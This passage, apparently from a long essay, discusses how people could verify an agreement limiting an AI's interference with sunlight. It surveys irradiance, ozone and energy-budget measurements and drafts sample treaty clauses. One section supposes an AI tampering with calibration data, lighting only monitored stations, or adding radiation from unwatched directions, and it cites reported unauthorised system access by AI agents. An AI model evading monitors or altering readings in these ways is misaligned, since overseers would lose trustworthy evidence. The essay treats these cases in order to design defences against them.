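Agreement on the spectrum would require a reference for comparison. Coddington and colleagues built one from SIM's readings during the quiet Sun of December 2019, with fine detail from other data. In 2022 an international committee of space agencies endorsed it as a standard. An extended version covers 115 to 200,000 nm and uses theory where there are no measurements. Before the team scaled it to match TIM's total, the extended spectrum summed to 1,361.5 ± 5.9 W/m².

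The older reference spectrum, ATLAS3, added up to about 25 W/m² more than the measured total. It was too bright in the infrared, by about 6 percent near 2,400 nm. The earlier SIM on SORCE inherited this error because its team had adjusted its infrared readings to match ATLAS3. A clause that named ATLAS3 as its baseline would have required more infrared than the Sun supplied.

### X-rays and extreme ultraviolet

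Separate instruments measure wavelengths too short for SIM. The American GOES weather satellites monitor the Sun's X-rays and extreme ultraviolet (about 10–121 nm), mainly to warn of solar storms. These bands together carry less than 0.01 W/m², so an instrument that measures the total can barely detect them. On 28 October 2003, GOES recorded a flare whose X-rays peaked at about 0.0017 W/m². TIM also recorded this flare, the first detected in the total, but only because the flare emitted far more energy at longer wavelengths.

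Gamma-ray telescopes are even more sensitive. If the burst that destroyed a third of the ozone layer in the models were spread over a year, it would add only 3 milliwatts per square metre, which TIM could not detect. A gamma-ray telescope would measure it as tens of millions of times stronger than the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest steady sources in the sky.

Coverage is weaker just below 200 nm. Light at 175–200 nm helps make ozone, and SORCE measured it until 2020 with a second spectrometer, SOLSTICE. TSIS-1 has no equivalent. Most of the power that makes ozone lies at 200–242 nm, within SIM's range, but an agreement to protect the ozone layer would need regular measurements of the shorter wavelengths too.

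### A false trend in the ultraviolet

Between 2004 and 2009, as the Sun grew quieter, the SIM on SORCE recorded a drop of 0.35 W/m² in ultraviolet at 250–300 nm, where the Sun delivers about 13 W/m². Instruments in earlier cycles had found a drop of only about 0.1 W/m². Over the same period, SIM's readings of red light at 600–700 nm rose by 0.3 W/m². The two changes nearly cancelled, so the data appeared to show the Sun emitting less ultraviolet and more visible light, a shift that a total energy budget would permit.

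Joanna Haigh and colleagues (2010) put SORCE's readings for 2004–2007 into a model of the atmosphere, and ozone decreased below about 45 km and increased above that. More visible light reached the lower atmosphere, so a quieter Sun would have warmed the surface slightly instead of cooling it. If the readings were right, scientists had misunderstood how the solar cycle affects climate.

Most of the later evidence pointed to the instrument:

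- SOLSTICE, on the same satellite, recorded only about a third as much change at 240–260 nm.
- SIM's ultraviolet readings kept falling through the solar minimum of 2008–2009, when other signs of solar activity had levelled off.
- VIRGO's three colour sensors, at 402, 500 and 862 nm, rose and fell in step with the total between 2002 and 2012.
- In 2020 Mauceri and colleagues reanalysed SIM's raw data on the condition that its bands add up to TIM's total. The large ultraviolet trend disappeared.
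- TSIS-1 has found visible and infrared light rising with the total in the current cycle.

SORCE's SIM had only two channels, and both aged quickly in their early years. Richard and colleagues conclude that its operators probably corrected for too little ageing. TSIS-1 observed a different solar cycle, so it cannot directly disprove SIM's readings from 2004–2009, but few researchers now defend them.

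The way researchers settled the dispute would be a problem for an inspector. They doubted SIM partly because its readings differed from the Sun's behaviour in earlier cycles. That is sensible when nobody can interfere with sunlight, but if an AI could, the same reasoning might lead people to dismiss a real change as an instrument fault. Settling the dispute also took about ten years. SIM's third channel is the best improvement here because it measures the instrument's ageing without assuming how the Sun should behave.

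### How much each band varies naturally

A limit on any band has to allow for the Sun's own changes, which are much larger at short wavelengths. The table gives Richard and colleagues' results from March 2018, near the quietest part of the solar cycle, to January 2023, when activity was still rising. The last column is the uncertainty left after they corrected for ageing.

| Wavelength | Natural change | Uncertainty per year |
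|---|---|---|
| 202 nm | 7–8% | 0.04% |
| 251 nm | 3.5% | 0.015–0.04% |
| 280 nm | 7–8% | 0.015% |
| 471 nm | 0.15% | 0.002–0.005% |
| 1,035 nm | Less than 0.06% | 0.002–0.005% |

The value at 280 nm is high because magnesium in the Sun's outer layers emits strongly there when the Sun is active. Ultraviolet accounts for nearly half of the variation in total solar irradiance, although it carries less than a tenth of the power. Extreme ultraviolet can double over a solar cycle, and X-rays can rise more than a thousandfold during a flare.

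A single percentage tolerance for the whole spectrum would therefore work badly. Changes in the Sun's ultraviolet output would constantly exceed the 0.1 percent that suits visible light. Raising the tolerance to 8 percent to accommodate the shortest ultraviolet would allow a loss of 42 W/m² in visible light.

The Sun's total output may also drift over centuries. In two models, the total rose by 2.1–5.9 W/m² between 1700, when the Sun had been unusually quiet for decades, and 1986. Chatzistergos, Krivova and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating solar irradiance reconstructions*, found that both models had joined old and modern records incorrectly. With better data, the estimated rise fell to 0.1–0.44 W/m². They conclude that the true change since 1700 is probably below 1 W/m². An agreement meant to last for centuries would need to allow for a drift of about that size.

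### Keeping the record going

TSIS-1's records of total sunlight and its spectrum both depend on continuity between missions. When SORCE and TSIS-1 operated together from 2018 to 2020, SORCE measured a total 0.88 W/m² lower than TSIS-1 did. Because the measurements overlapped, researchers could tell that the difference came from the instruments and correct for it. Without the overlap, it could have looked like a real increase of 110 terawatts in the sunlight reaching Earth.

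TSIS-1 began its planned five-year mission in March 2018 and has run for more than eight years. In *Total and Spectral Solar Irradiance Sensor*, LASP, the University of Colorado laboratory that built it, describes it as still operating, and Kopp's page listed new data in June 2026. On the space station, visiting spacecraft, spacewalks and badly placed solar panels interrupt its view of the Sun, and for about a week each May and December the station's orbit leaves too little time for full scans. By January 2023, SIM had produced a complete daily spectrum on only 85 percent of days.

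Its successor, TSIS-2, will carry nearly identical instruments on its own satellite. In 2024 Richard and colleagues expected it to launch in 2025, but LASP's *TSIS-2* page now gives 2027. NASA plans to bring the space station down in the early 2030s, so there should still be time for an overlap if TSIS-1 lasts and the launch doesn't slip much further. The launch could also fail. NASA's Glory satellite, which carried a new TIM, failed to reach orbit in 2011, and NASA had to send up a spare TIM two years later in case SORCE stopped working.

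VIRGO, the two radiometers on Fengyun-3E and a small American test satellite launched in 2022 are among the other monitors of the total, so its record would probably continue without a break if TSIS-1 failed. The spectral record is less secure because the international reference spectrum depends mainly on SIM, although Fengyun-3E also carries a spectral monitor. If SIM stopped before TSIS-2 began, scientists would have to compare two instruments, each with an uncertainty of up to 0.5 percent. By the same standard of proof as before, a shift from visible light to infrared during the gap would have to reach about 7 W/m² before anyone could clearly show it.

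## Measuring timing, place and direction, and trusting the readings

Scientists calculate how much sunlight arrives at each place on top of the atmosphere from Earth's orbit and one measured quantity, the total solar irradiance, because no instrument measures it place by place. Loeb, Doelling and colleagues (2018) explain in *Clouds and the Earth’s Radiant Energy System (CERES) Energy Balanced and Filled* how they do this for CERES, a group of NASA instruments that measure the sunlight Earth reflects and the heat it emits. They divide the globe into boxes one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. For every box and every hour, they multiply the total solar irradiance by the average cosine of the Sun's angle from overhead and adjust for Earth's distance from the Sun. This produces more than 1.5 million values a day.

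This works only while the Sun is the only strong source and nothing blocks its light. If shades and mirrors moved 1 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's sunlight to the south, the north would absorb 2.4 W/m² less and reflect about 1 W/m² less. CERES scientists find the absorbed sunlight by subtracting the measured reflected sunlight from the calculated incoming sunlight. Their figure for incoming sunlight would not change, so they would conclude that the north was absorbing about 1 W/m² more.

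Comparing radiometer readings from different places would help locate a change in sunlight. TIM, the radiometer on the space station, passes over both hemispheres every hour and a half, so sorting its readings by position would easily reveal a 1 percent difference that a daily average could hide. The European radiometer VIRGO is about 1.5 million km closer to the Sun. If something blocked light between VIRGO and Earth, only the readings near Earth would fall.

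### Timing

TIM takes a reading every 50 seconds, according to McWilliam and colleagues, and its operators combine the readings into daily averages. Sunlight flickering 12 times a second would go through 600 cycles between readings.

Much faster light sensors already orbit Earth for other purposes. The lightning mappers on US weather satellites take 500 images a second of the Americas and nearby oceans, in a narrow band around 777 nm where lightning is bright. Each pixel is about 8 km across at best. The software subtracts the steady background and keeps sudden flashes, so the mappers also record large meteors. A similar European instrument covers Europe and Africa. All these instruments point down at Earth, but a flash of sunlight would reach them after reflecting off clouds and the ground. They would not register a flash confined to wavelengths outside their band.

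US navigation satellites carry light sensors that detect nuclear explosions, whose flash has two peaks within about a second. Governments keep most of these data secret. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash far south of Africa. The readings from its two light sensors did not match each other as they had for earlier explosions. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and the argument continues.

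NASA's Fermi satellite monitors gamma rays from all of the sky that Earth does not block, and times each photon to within a few millionths of a second. Very strong bursts overwhelm such detectors. One in October 2022 was too bright for most of them to measure properly, although it delivered only about 0.2 millijoules per square metre. The burst that destroyed a third of the ozone layer in the models would deliver half a billion times as much. Detectors would record when it happened, but scientists might have to estimate its size from its effects on the upper atmosphere.

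### Place

The best ground measurements come from the Baseline Surface Radiation Network, which has roughly 60 stations from the Arctic to the South Pole. The stations measure sunlight every second and store one-minute averages. The target accuracy for total sunlight is about 2 percent. A larger archive holds monthly averages from about 2,500 places, many of them in Europe. Both have few stations in central Africa, the Amazon and Central Asia, and almost none on the open ocean.

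These instruments are under the air and clouds, so they cannot directly measure what arrives at the top of the atmosphere. Observers can work it out on a clear day by following the direct beam as the Sun rises or sets. At a single wavelength, its strength $I$ obeys

$$\ln I=\ln I_0-\tau m$$

where $I_0$ is the strength above the atmosphere, $\tau$ measures how much the air weakens the beam, and $m$ is the length of its path through the air, with $m=1$ when the Sun is overhead. Plotting $\ln I$ against $m$ gives a straight line, and extending it to $m=0$ gives $I_0$. On high mountains with steady, clean air, this method is accurate to about 0.2–0.5 percent.

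AERONET, a network of several hundred instruments that measure haze, calibrates its reference instruments in this way on Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at Izaña in Tenerife. At other sites, analysts treat $I_0$ as known and solve for $\tau$. With the Sun overhead, a 1 percent loss of sunlight would look like a rise of 0.01 in $\tau$, which is no larger than the network's usual error. Both calibration sites are in the Northern Hemisphere, so a loss of sunlight there would distort the calibration of instruments everywhere. Comparing $I_0$ measured on mountains in both hemispheres would be a better test and would not require a satellite.

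### Direction

Solar radiometers accept light from only a few degrees around the Sun. Ground instruments that track the Sun typically have a field of view 5° wide, which covers about 1/2,100 of the whole sky. If Peters's partial sphere sent Earth 27 W/m² of heat evenly from all directions, a radiometer with that field of view would receive 0.05 W/m² of it. TIM drifts by only about 0.014 W/m² a year, but the Sun's variation could still hide a change of 0.05 W/m².

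CERES would not reveal this heat either. Each instrument views empty space during every scan, treats that reading as zero and subtracts it from the measurement of Earth, so it would also subtract any heat glow from the sky. Once Earth had warmed enough to emit the extra 27 W/m², CERES would show about the same outgoing heat as before.

The glow would be easy to detect with an infrared telescope because it would be roughly a million times brighter than the warm dust between the planets. The WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at wavelengths up to 22 micrometres in 2010. NASA's SPHEREx, launched in 2025, maps it at 0.75–5 micrometres every six months. No satellite appears to be surveying the whole sky at longer wavelengths now. Surveys like these scan a ring of sky at about a right angle to the Sun, so they could miss a brief beam from another direction.

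Images of the solar disc would help detect shades in front of the Sun. McWilliam and colleagues use data from a NASA satellite that photographs the disc every 45 seconds with a resolution of one arcsecond, about 1/1,900 of the Sun's width. At a distance of 1.5 million km, an object that spans one arcsecond is about 7 km wide. Smaller shades would dim the image without showing an outline.

Visible light from mirrors is the easiest case. A mirror that lights a place is visible from there unless clouds are in the way. An ordinary camera with a wide lens and a dark filter could record the mirror's position, and two cameras far apart could measure its distance.

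### Ozone and ultraviolet at the ground

An inspector can also look for the effects of changed radiation. Ground stations have measured ozone since the 1920s with the Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, such as 305.5 and 325.4 nm. Ozone absorbs the shorter wavelength much more strongly, so the less of it arrives relative to the longer one, the more ozone there is overhead.

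The calculation of ozone from ground measurements assumes that the Sun's spectrum is steady. If someone increased the incoming light near 305 nm by 20 percent, a ground instrument would show about 40–55 Dobson units too little ozone. Satellites that measure reflected ultraviolet also view the Sun regularly, so they can correct for most of such a change. If ground stations measured a loss of ozone and satellites did not, changed sunlight would be one possible explanation.

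The amount of ultraviolet at the ground is more direct evidence of danger. About 200 Brewer spectrophotometers around the world measure it wavelength by wavelength, to within roughly 5 percent. They would show a 36 percent rise in UV-B within days if the sky were clear. Satellite maps of ultraviolet at the ground are less useful here because scientists calculate them from ozone and cloud data, assuming a fixed solar spectrum.

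Ozone varies widely. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) reports that the ozone column over southern middle and high latitudes was up to 60 Dobson units above normal in 2025. Long-term changes can also be hard to explain. In eKathimerini's *What happens when NASA loses eyes on Earth?*, the atmospheric scientist Ross Salawitch says that the layer over populated northern regions should be recovering but had hardly changed in a decade. An inspector who saw ozone fall would have to rule out volcanoes, wildfires, industrial chemicals and unusual winds before attributing the fall to the incoming light.

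Measuring ozone and related gases at different heights makes this easier. *Decade-long Ozone Profile Record from Suomi NPP OMPS Limb Profiler* describes a satellite instrument that used scattered sunlight to measure ozone from 12.5 to 57.5 km, with a vertical resolution of about 2 km over most of that range. The Microwave Limb Sounder on NASA's Aura satellite measures microwaves that the gases emit, so it works at night and does not depend on the Sun's spectrum. It also measures chlorine and nitrogen compounds that help identify the cause of an ozone loss.

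Aura's science is due to end in August 2028. *The Imminent Data Desert* warns that no confirmed mission will provide daily, near-global profiles of stratospheric composition afterwards. Only ozone will be better covered. The NOAA-21 satellite carries a newer limb profiler, and two more are due to follow. The European Space Agency's Altius will also measure ozone profiles, but Next Spaceflight lists its launch as no earlier than 2028. These instruments could detect ozone loss without revealing its cause.

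### Earth's energy imbalance

Earth's energy imbalance is the energy the planet absorbs minus the heat it sends to space. Loeb (2026), in *State of CERES*, gives these global averages, in W/m²:

| | March 2000–February 2010 | March 2016–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming sunlight | 340.14 | 340.23 |
| Absorbed sunlight | 240.73 | 242.12 |
| Outgoing heat | 240.20 | 240.87 |
| Imbalance | 0.53 | 1.25 |

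The imbalance has more than doubled, and hardly any of the increase comes from brighter sunlight. Earth reflects less than it did.

CERES alone could not have established these levels. Loeb and colleagues put its calibration error at 1 percent for reflected sunlight and 0.75 percent for heat, equivalent to about 2 W/m² of the total leaving Earth. Before adjustment, the readings give an imbalance of about 4.3 W/m², which is far too large. The team therefore adjusted them once so that the average imbalance for July 2005 to June 2015 matched the 0.71 W/m² calculated from measurements of stored heat. Most of this heat is in the ocean, where several thousand Argo floats drifting around the world measure temperature down to 2 km. After the adjustment, CERES supplies the changes from month to month.

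This adjustment can also compensate for an error in the assumed sunlight. NASA's *CERES_EBAF_Ed4.2 and Ed4.2.1 Data Quality Summary* (2025) describes a switch to a record of the solar total that is on average about 0.16 W/m² higher. The imbalance for 2000–2022 changed by less than 0.02 W/m², because the team fitted it to the same ocean value again.

Ocean heat is a useful check because it responds to absorbed energy of any wavelength, from any direction. But the ocean is so large that an imbalance of 1.25 W/m² warms its upper 2 km by only about 0.007 °C a year. In the simple climate model, the 16 W/m² of waste heat would eventually warm the ground by 3 degrees. It would at first warm the water more than ten times as fast as the 1.25 W/m² imbalance does, and the floats should detect that within months. An extra 0.1 W/m² might take decades to show, and moving sunlight around without changing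 the amount absorbed might not affect the imbalance.

In March 2026, about 45 scientists met in Germany to discuss Earth's growing energy imbalance. Loeb reports that they were highly confident that it grew by 0.3–0.5 W/m² per decade from 2005 to 2024. Ocean measurements alone give 0.3 W/m² per decade and CERES about 0.45, though their uncertainties overlap. Climate models produce a smaller increase than either.

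Loeb lists five possible reasons for the gap between models and measurements, with what seems to be a count of votes for each. Underestimated influences on the climate, particularly from haze, got twelve votes, and unusual patterns, such as in sea temperature, got eight. Inadequate theory and a climate more sensitive than scientists had thought got five each. An error in CERES got none, and the group considered it unlikely to explain the full gap. If an AI added a few tenths of a watt from a direction that no radiometer covered, the effect could go unnoticed amid this disagreement.

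The pattern of the change can help identify its cause. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?* says that a good explanation must fit the changes in sunlight and heat separately, under clear and cloudy skies, and in different regions. Dimmer sunlight would reduce reflection from ice, desert and cloud by the same percentage, whereas melting ice or thinning cloud would reduce it only where the ice melted or the cloud thinned.

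### The satellites at the end of 2026

CERES is running short of satellites. Terra, launched in 1999, stopped collecting science data on 1 December 2026, according to Infobae's *El satélite Terra de la NASA dejó de recolectar datos científicos* (2026). Data from another CERES satellite, Suomi NPP, were due to end on 2 November 2026, according to NASA's *Suomi NPP Observations to Cease on November 2, 2026* (2026). The remaining two are NOAA-20, launched in 2017, and Aqua, which should finish its science in September 2027, according to NASA's article *Terra*.

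The main CERES record has relied on NOAA-20 alone since April 2022. The Terra and Aqua satellites had begun to pass over each place at a different time of day, when there may be more or less cloud. NASA warns that a 15-minute shift in passing time can change a region's monthly figure for reflected sunlight by 2 W/m². An inspector could mistake this difference for a real change in the radiation.

A successor, Libera, is due to launch in 2027 on the weather satellite JPSS-4. Loeb reports no plans for a similar instrument after it. NOAA-20 and JPSS-4 will follow the same orbit but never pass over the same place at the same time. The teams plan to compare each instrument with weather satellites that stay above one point on the equator.

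Other missions could fill only part of a gap. The radiometer on Europe's EarthCARE agrees with CERES to within 1–3 percent, but the instrument runs for only five days in every 20 to limit wear on its rotating parts. CLARREO Pathfinder would measure reflected sunlight much more accurately than past satellites, but NASA lists no launch date for it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) warns that political and funding decisions threaten both the satellite and the ocean measurements. These records may not continue through the 2030s, and an agreement meant to last for centuries would depend on them.

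### When the other party could alter the readings

All this assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the inspector. An AI able to build structures around the Sun might also be able to alter data, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Each CERES value depends on calibration software, weather data and images from other satellites, so tampering with any of these could produce a false value even if the instrument worked perfectly.

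More instruments help only if their errors are independent. If $n$ observers each have an independent error $\sigma_i$ and all share an error $\sigma_s$, the error of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{mean}}=\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}}$$

If 10,000 observers each have an independent error of 20 percent, their average can measure a common change to within 0.2 percent. If they also share an error of 1 percent, perhaps because they use the same software, the average will be wrong by about 1 percent no matter how many more observers join. Instruments that work on different physical principles are less likely to share a fault or be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering.

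Some useful ones need no electronics to make their record:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine recorder | A glass sphere focuses direct sunlight and burns a line in a card | A second sun on the same path would burn the same line |
| Polysulphone film | UV-B makes the plastic absorb more ultraviolet | Errors of 10 percent or more, and it saturates within about a day of strong sun |
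| Ferrioxalate solution | Ultraviolet and blue light change the charge of iron atoms, which a dye then reveals | Needs careful laboratory work |
| Bacterial spores on film | Ultraviolet damages their DNA, and fewer grow afterwards | Results take a day or more |
| Wild plants | Flowering and growth respond to light over whole seasons | Weather, pests and soil also affect them |

The spores are especially useful because their response curve resembles the one for DNA damage. Light concentrated at 305 nm would kill far more of them than the same number of watts at 315 nm, but a meter for total UV-B would not distinguish the two. None of these checks could detect a change of 0.01 percent in the total. Reading the film or solution with a networked scanner would again leave the data open to alteration, but people can compare some colour changes with a printed chart.

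Sealed reference detectors can be much more accurate. A group of radiometers in Davos, Switzerland, is already the world reference for measuring direct sunlight on the ground, and countries bring their own instruments there every five years for comparison. For an agreement with an AI, several groups of people could store matched detectors in the dark and open a few each year to compare with the working instruments. If someone had altered 5 percent of the working instruments, checking 60 chosen at random would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The method fails if the tampering happened before anyone sealed the references, or if the person making the comparison is dishonest.

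An AI could also supply the correct sunlight only where it knew people were measuring, without tampering with any instrument. Lighting a spot 5 km across around each of the 60 baseline stations would cover about 1,200 km², or roughly two millionths of Earth's surface. The stations that track the Sun would still show the difference if the extra light came from mirrors elsewhere in the sky. The AI would find it harder to target portable instruments whose locations nobody had announced in advance.

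Large changes in sunlight are harder to hide because so many people would observe them. Light falls on everyone outdoors, and tens of millions of homes have solar panels whose output depends on it. To hide the loss of a tenth of the sunlight, an AI would have to restore it at all these places or falsify the evidence from meters, film, thermometers and harvests together. Secret access to a central database would not let it stop people from seeing a second shadow. Small changes are harder to detect because people's eyes adapt and dust can cut a panel's output by several percent. To find a 1 percent loss, people would have to combine many readings, and if they did that over a network the AI could alter, they would also need to exchange some of the records on paper.

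## Writing radiation terms that cover the gaps

An agreement could close the gaps in a limit on total watts by setting separate limits for each band of the spectrum, time of day and region of the globe, or by limiting the radiation's effects on living things and the air. It could also require the AI to leave natural sunlight alone, or hold it responsible for results on Earth, such as the thickness of the ozone layer. The sample clauses below are invented.

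### Separate limits for each band, period and region

> The average power arriving from all directions must stay within 0.5 percent of the figure in the annex, or 10 percent for ultraviolet, in each of 20 wavelength bands and 18 belts of latitude. These limits apply to averages over a hundredth of a second, a second, an hour, a day, a month and a year. X-rays and gamma rays have upper limits only.

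Radio engineers have worked with rules of this kind for decades. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, limits the power that satellites may send to the ground. For geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, the ITU allows 10⁻¹⁵ W/m² in any 4 kHz of the 10.7–11.7 GHz band if the signal arrives within 5° of the horizon. The limit rises with the angle above the horizon and reaches 10⁻¹⁴ W/m² at 25° and above. A satellite that filled the whole band at the higher level would add 2.5 billionths of a watt per square metre, so a total budget with a tolerance of 1 W/m² would allow 400 million such signals.

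These tiny powers matter because a receiver picks up a narrow band and its dish collects mostly from one direction. A dish with an effective area of 1 m², pointed straight at a source of 10⁻¹⁵ W/m², would collect about 60 times the thermal noise of a room-temperature receiver in 4 kHz. Satellites share some of their bands with line-of-sight radio relays (ITU, 1999), which are towers that pass signals to one another across country. The relays' dishes point almost horizontally, so the limit is strictest near the horizon.

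Fast-moving satellites in low orbits need a different rule, because now and then one of them crosses the line between a ground station and its geostationary satellite. ITU's *Space services*, an article of the international radio regulations, first adds up the signals from every satellite of a fleet that the station can see:

$$\text{epfd}=10\log_{10}\sum_i \frac{P_i\,G_t(\theta_i)}{4\pi d_i^2}\cdot\frac{G_r(\varphi_i)}{G_{r,\max}}$$

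Here $P_i$ is the power of satellite $i$, $G_t$ is how strongly its antenna transmits towards the station, and $d_i$ is its distance from the station. The last fraction works as a response curve over direction, giving the sensitivity of the station's dish towards that satellite as a share of its peak sensitivity.

The limit on the sum depends on the share of the time for which it must be met. For a 60 cm dish in the same band, the sum must not exceed 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ W/m² in any 40 kHz for 90 percent of the time, 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 99 percent, and 10⁻¹⁶ at any time. For a 10 m dish, the 99 percent limit is about 300 times lower. The rules also vary with latitude and cover satellites that only reflect radio waves. A clause on sunlight could use the same sliding scale, which allows rare peaks but, unlike a limit on the average, caps their height.

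Under the same article, a fleet that meets the numerical limits, including some extra ones for stations already in operation, counts as having met its general duty not to cause unacceptable interference. An agreement with an AI should avoid a similar rule for sunlight, because the AI could then keep its promise by meeting every number in the annex, whatever else it did to the radiation.

The spectrum could still change within a single band. Between 298 and 328 nm, sunburn depends so steeply on wavelength that moving power from one end of a 5 nm band to the other can change its effect almost threefold. Keeping that difference below 10 percent would require bands less than half a nanometre wide, or 66 bands for this range alone. The sample clause also doesn't specify direction, so it would allow some of the radiation to come from a second sun.

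More terms bring more false alarms. Twenty bands, six periods and 18 belts make 2,160 terms. Suppose measurement error sets off an alarm for each of them 1 percent of the time. If nothing is wrong, inspectors will still get

$$2{,}160\times 0.01\approx 22$$

alarms in each reporting period. If the errors are independent, the number will usually lie between 12 and 31, and the chance of a period with no alarms is about one in 2.7 billion. A real breach of one term would add one alarm to the usual 22, and nobody would notice the difference.

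Inspectors could demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1 percent per period, they would have to limit each term's false-alarm rate to about five in a million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a breach would then have to be almost 80 percent larger to trigger an alarm. Or they could check every alarm with a second instrument. If its errors are independent, both instruments will give a false alarm together only 0.01 percent of the time, which leaves one false alarm every four or five periods. But if each instrument alone catches a real breach 90 percent of the time, the two together confirm only 81 percent of breaches.

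The detail would also make things harder for the AI, because any structure that altered the light would have to get thousands of figures right. Leaving natural light alone would be the easiest way to comply. But an AI that stayed 0.4 percent below every figure could keep about 700 terawatts, some 35 times what humanity uses, without breaking any term. The terms would therefore also need a tighter limit on the total.

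### Doses weighted by response curves

> For each response curve in the annex, the daily dose at every place must stay within 3 percent of the dose that natural sunlight would have given there. Separate doses apply to the hours of darkness.

A single weighted dose does the work of the 66 narrow bands, because each wavelength counts according to the harm or good it does. The safety limit of 30 J/m² of ultraviolet in eight hours is a dose of this kind, and it is part of European Union law through *Non-coherent optical radiation*, an annex to a directive that protects workers. The dose is

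$$H_{\text{eff}}=\int_0^{8\,\text{h}}\int_{180\,\text{nm}}^{400\,\text{nm}}E(\lambda,t)\,S(\lambda)\,d\lambda\,dt$$

where $E$ is the spectral irradiance and $S$ is a response curve for skin and eyes that peaks at 270 nm.

This limit would not work unchanged for a whole planet. Strong summer sunshine can exceed it in well under an hour, and a planet that received no ultraviolet would meet it even as its ozone layer disappeared. The sample clause therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum, each tied to the natural dose.

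Harm depends on more than wavelength. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body whose limits many governments adopt, also considers how long the exposure lasts and how large the source appears. Its *Guidelines on Limits of Exposure to Laser Radiation* (2013) cover wavelengths from 180 nm to 1 mm and durations from a ten-trillionth of a second to about eight hours.

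Light injures the retina in different ways depending on how long the exposure lasts. Pulses shorter than a billionth of a second can tear electrons from atoms. For pulses shorter than about ten millionths of a second, the main danger is tiny bubbles that form around overheated grains of pigment. In exposures lasting from about a ten-thousandth of a second to a few seconds, the tissue gets too hot. Blue light that lasts longer than about ten seconds does chemical damage, which depends on the total dose. ICNIRP therefore sets two limits for the retina, one for heat and one for chemical damage, and visible laser light has to meet both.

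The limit for heat is a product:

$$EL=EL_{\min}\times C_A(\lambda)\times C_C(\lambda)\times C_E(\alpha)$$

$EL_{\min}$ is the strictest limit for a given duration. $C_A$ adjusts for how much light the pigment behind the retina absorbs, and $C_C$ adjusts for how much the front of the eye absorbs before the light reaches the retina. $C_E$ depends on the angle $\alpha$ that the source spans. The eye focuses light from a point source, making it about 100,000 times as strong on the retina as on the cornea. Light from a larger source spreads over more of the retina, so the permitted exposure rises with $\alpha$, up to a maximum that ICNIRP varies with duration.

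A source narrower than 1.5 milliradians, about a twelfth of a degree, counts as a point. The Sun is about 9.3 milliradians wide, so for exposures of a quarter of a second or more, its limit is about six times that of a point source. A laser in space would look like a point, so its limit would be about a sixth of the limit for a source as wide as the Sun at the same wavelength. A clause written in watts per square metre would not reflect this difference.

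Repeated pulses lower the limit further, because the energy per pulse needed to cause injury falls as the number of pulses $n$ rises, at most about as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 pulses, each may cause injury at as little as a tenth of the energy a single pulse would need.

ICNIRP's rules also show how much scientists would have to know to write such terms for the whole planet. The rules cover only injuries to people that appear soon after exposure. ICNIRP acknowledges that little is generally known about injury thresholds for long-term exposure, but an agreement with an AI might last for centuries. Even one organ, such as the eye, can need several curves. ICNIRP's (2013) guidelines for ordinary light sources extend the curves for the retina down to 300 nm, where separate ultraviolet rules already cover the skin, cornea and lens.

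Plankton, crops, insects and ozone would each need a curve, and the design would give no protection against effects without one. Climate doesn't fit the design well, because the effect of a watt at one latitude depends on winds, clouds and ice everywhere else. This design would probably restrict the AI least, since it could change any property of the light that no curve covered.

### What the unobstructed Sun would have sent

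> The whole solar disc must be visible from the top of the atmosphere wherever the Sun is above the horizon. Nothing the AI builds may block, filter or redirect sunlight on its way to Earth. Nothing it builds may send Earth any other radiation, except up to 0.01 W/m² of thermal infrared, averaged over the globe.

A natural baseline needs no list of wavelengths or response curves. It protects the polarisation of the sky, the length of the night and anything else life depends on, including things nobody has discovered yet. It already includes natural variation, so the terms need no tolerance for sunspots, flares or eclipses. Inspectors can look for structures that change the light as well as for the changes themselves.

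The ITU already gives this protection to the far side of the Moon and to the nearby space where the Moon blocks signals from Earth's neighbourhood. Its rules prohibit harmful emissions there at every radio frequency, with a few exceptions for uses such as supporting space research. Governments decide together what level counts as harmful.

The sample clause needs its exception for heat because everything warm emits some. The exception's limit, a yearly average of 0.01 W/m², would warm the ground by about 0.002 °C in the simple climate model. The partial sphere of solar panels that Peters described would send Earth about 27 W/m², so its owner would have to cut that by a factor of 2,700 to comply. The exception covers only thermal infrared because a damaging gamma-ray burst would fit within the same yearly average.

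A swarm's owner would lose almost no sunlight under this clause but would have less freedom in where to place the collectors and how to get rid of their heat. That could be a major constraint on a design like Peters's, which surrounds Earth, and a smaller one on collectors that can turn their warm sides away from Earth.

If collectors surround the Sun and all the instruments sit behind them, nobody can directly measure the radiation Earth would have received without them. Inspectors would need a radiometer closer to the Sun than the innermost collector, or a model based on images of the Sun's surface. The AI would also have to promise not to alter the Sun itself.

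The clause forbids the AI to shield Earth from a natural gamma-ray burst. It also rules out a sunshade that people might want against global warming. The radio rules allow exceptions by consent, so satellite fleets may exceed their limits over any country whose government agrees. Consent is harder to arrange for a sunshade because it dims sunlight in every country at once.

### Results on Earth

> In each latitude belt, the yearly average ozone column must stay within 5 percent of what it would have been without the AI's structures, and the yearly average temperature must stay within 0.5 °C of what it would have been without them.

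American regulators recently moved from limits on radio power to limits on its results. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), adopted on 30 April, replaces the ITU limits on low-orbit fleets for three frequency ranges within the United States. Most of it took effect on 13 July. If a fleet's operator and a geostationary operator cannot agree on terms of their own, the fleet must meet these:

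- It may reduce the data a geostationary link carries by at most 3 percent, averaged over time.
- It may increase the time that the link is unavailable by at most 0.1 percentage points.
- For links that cannot adapt their signal to interference, the interference must stay about 11 times weaker than the noise for 80 percent of the time.
- Its satellites must keep at least 3° away from the ring of geostationary satellites, as seen from the ground.

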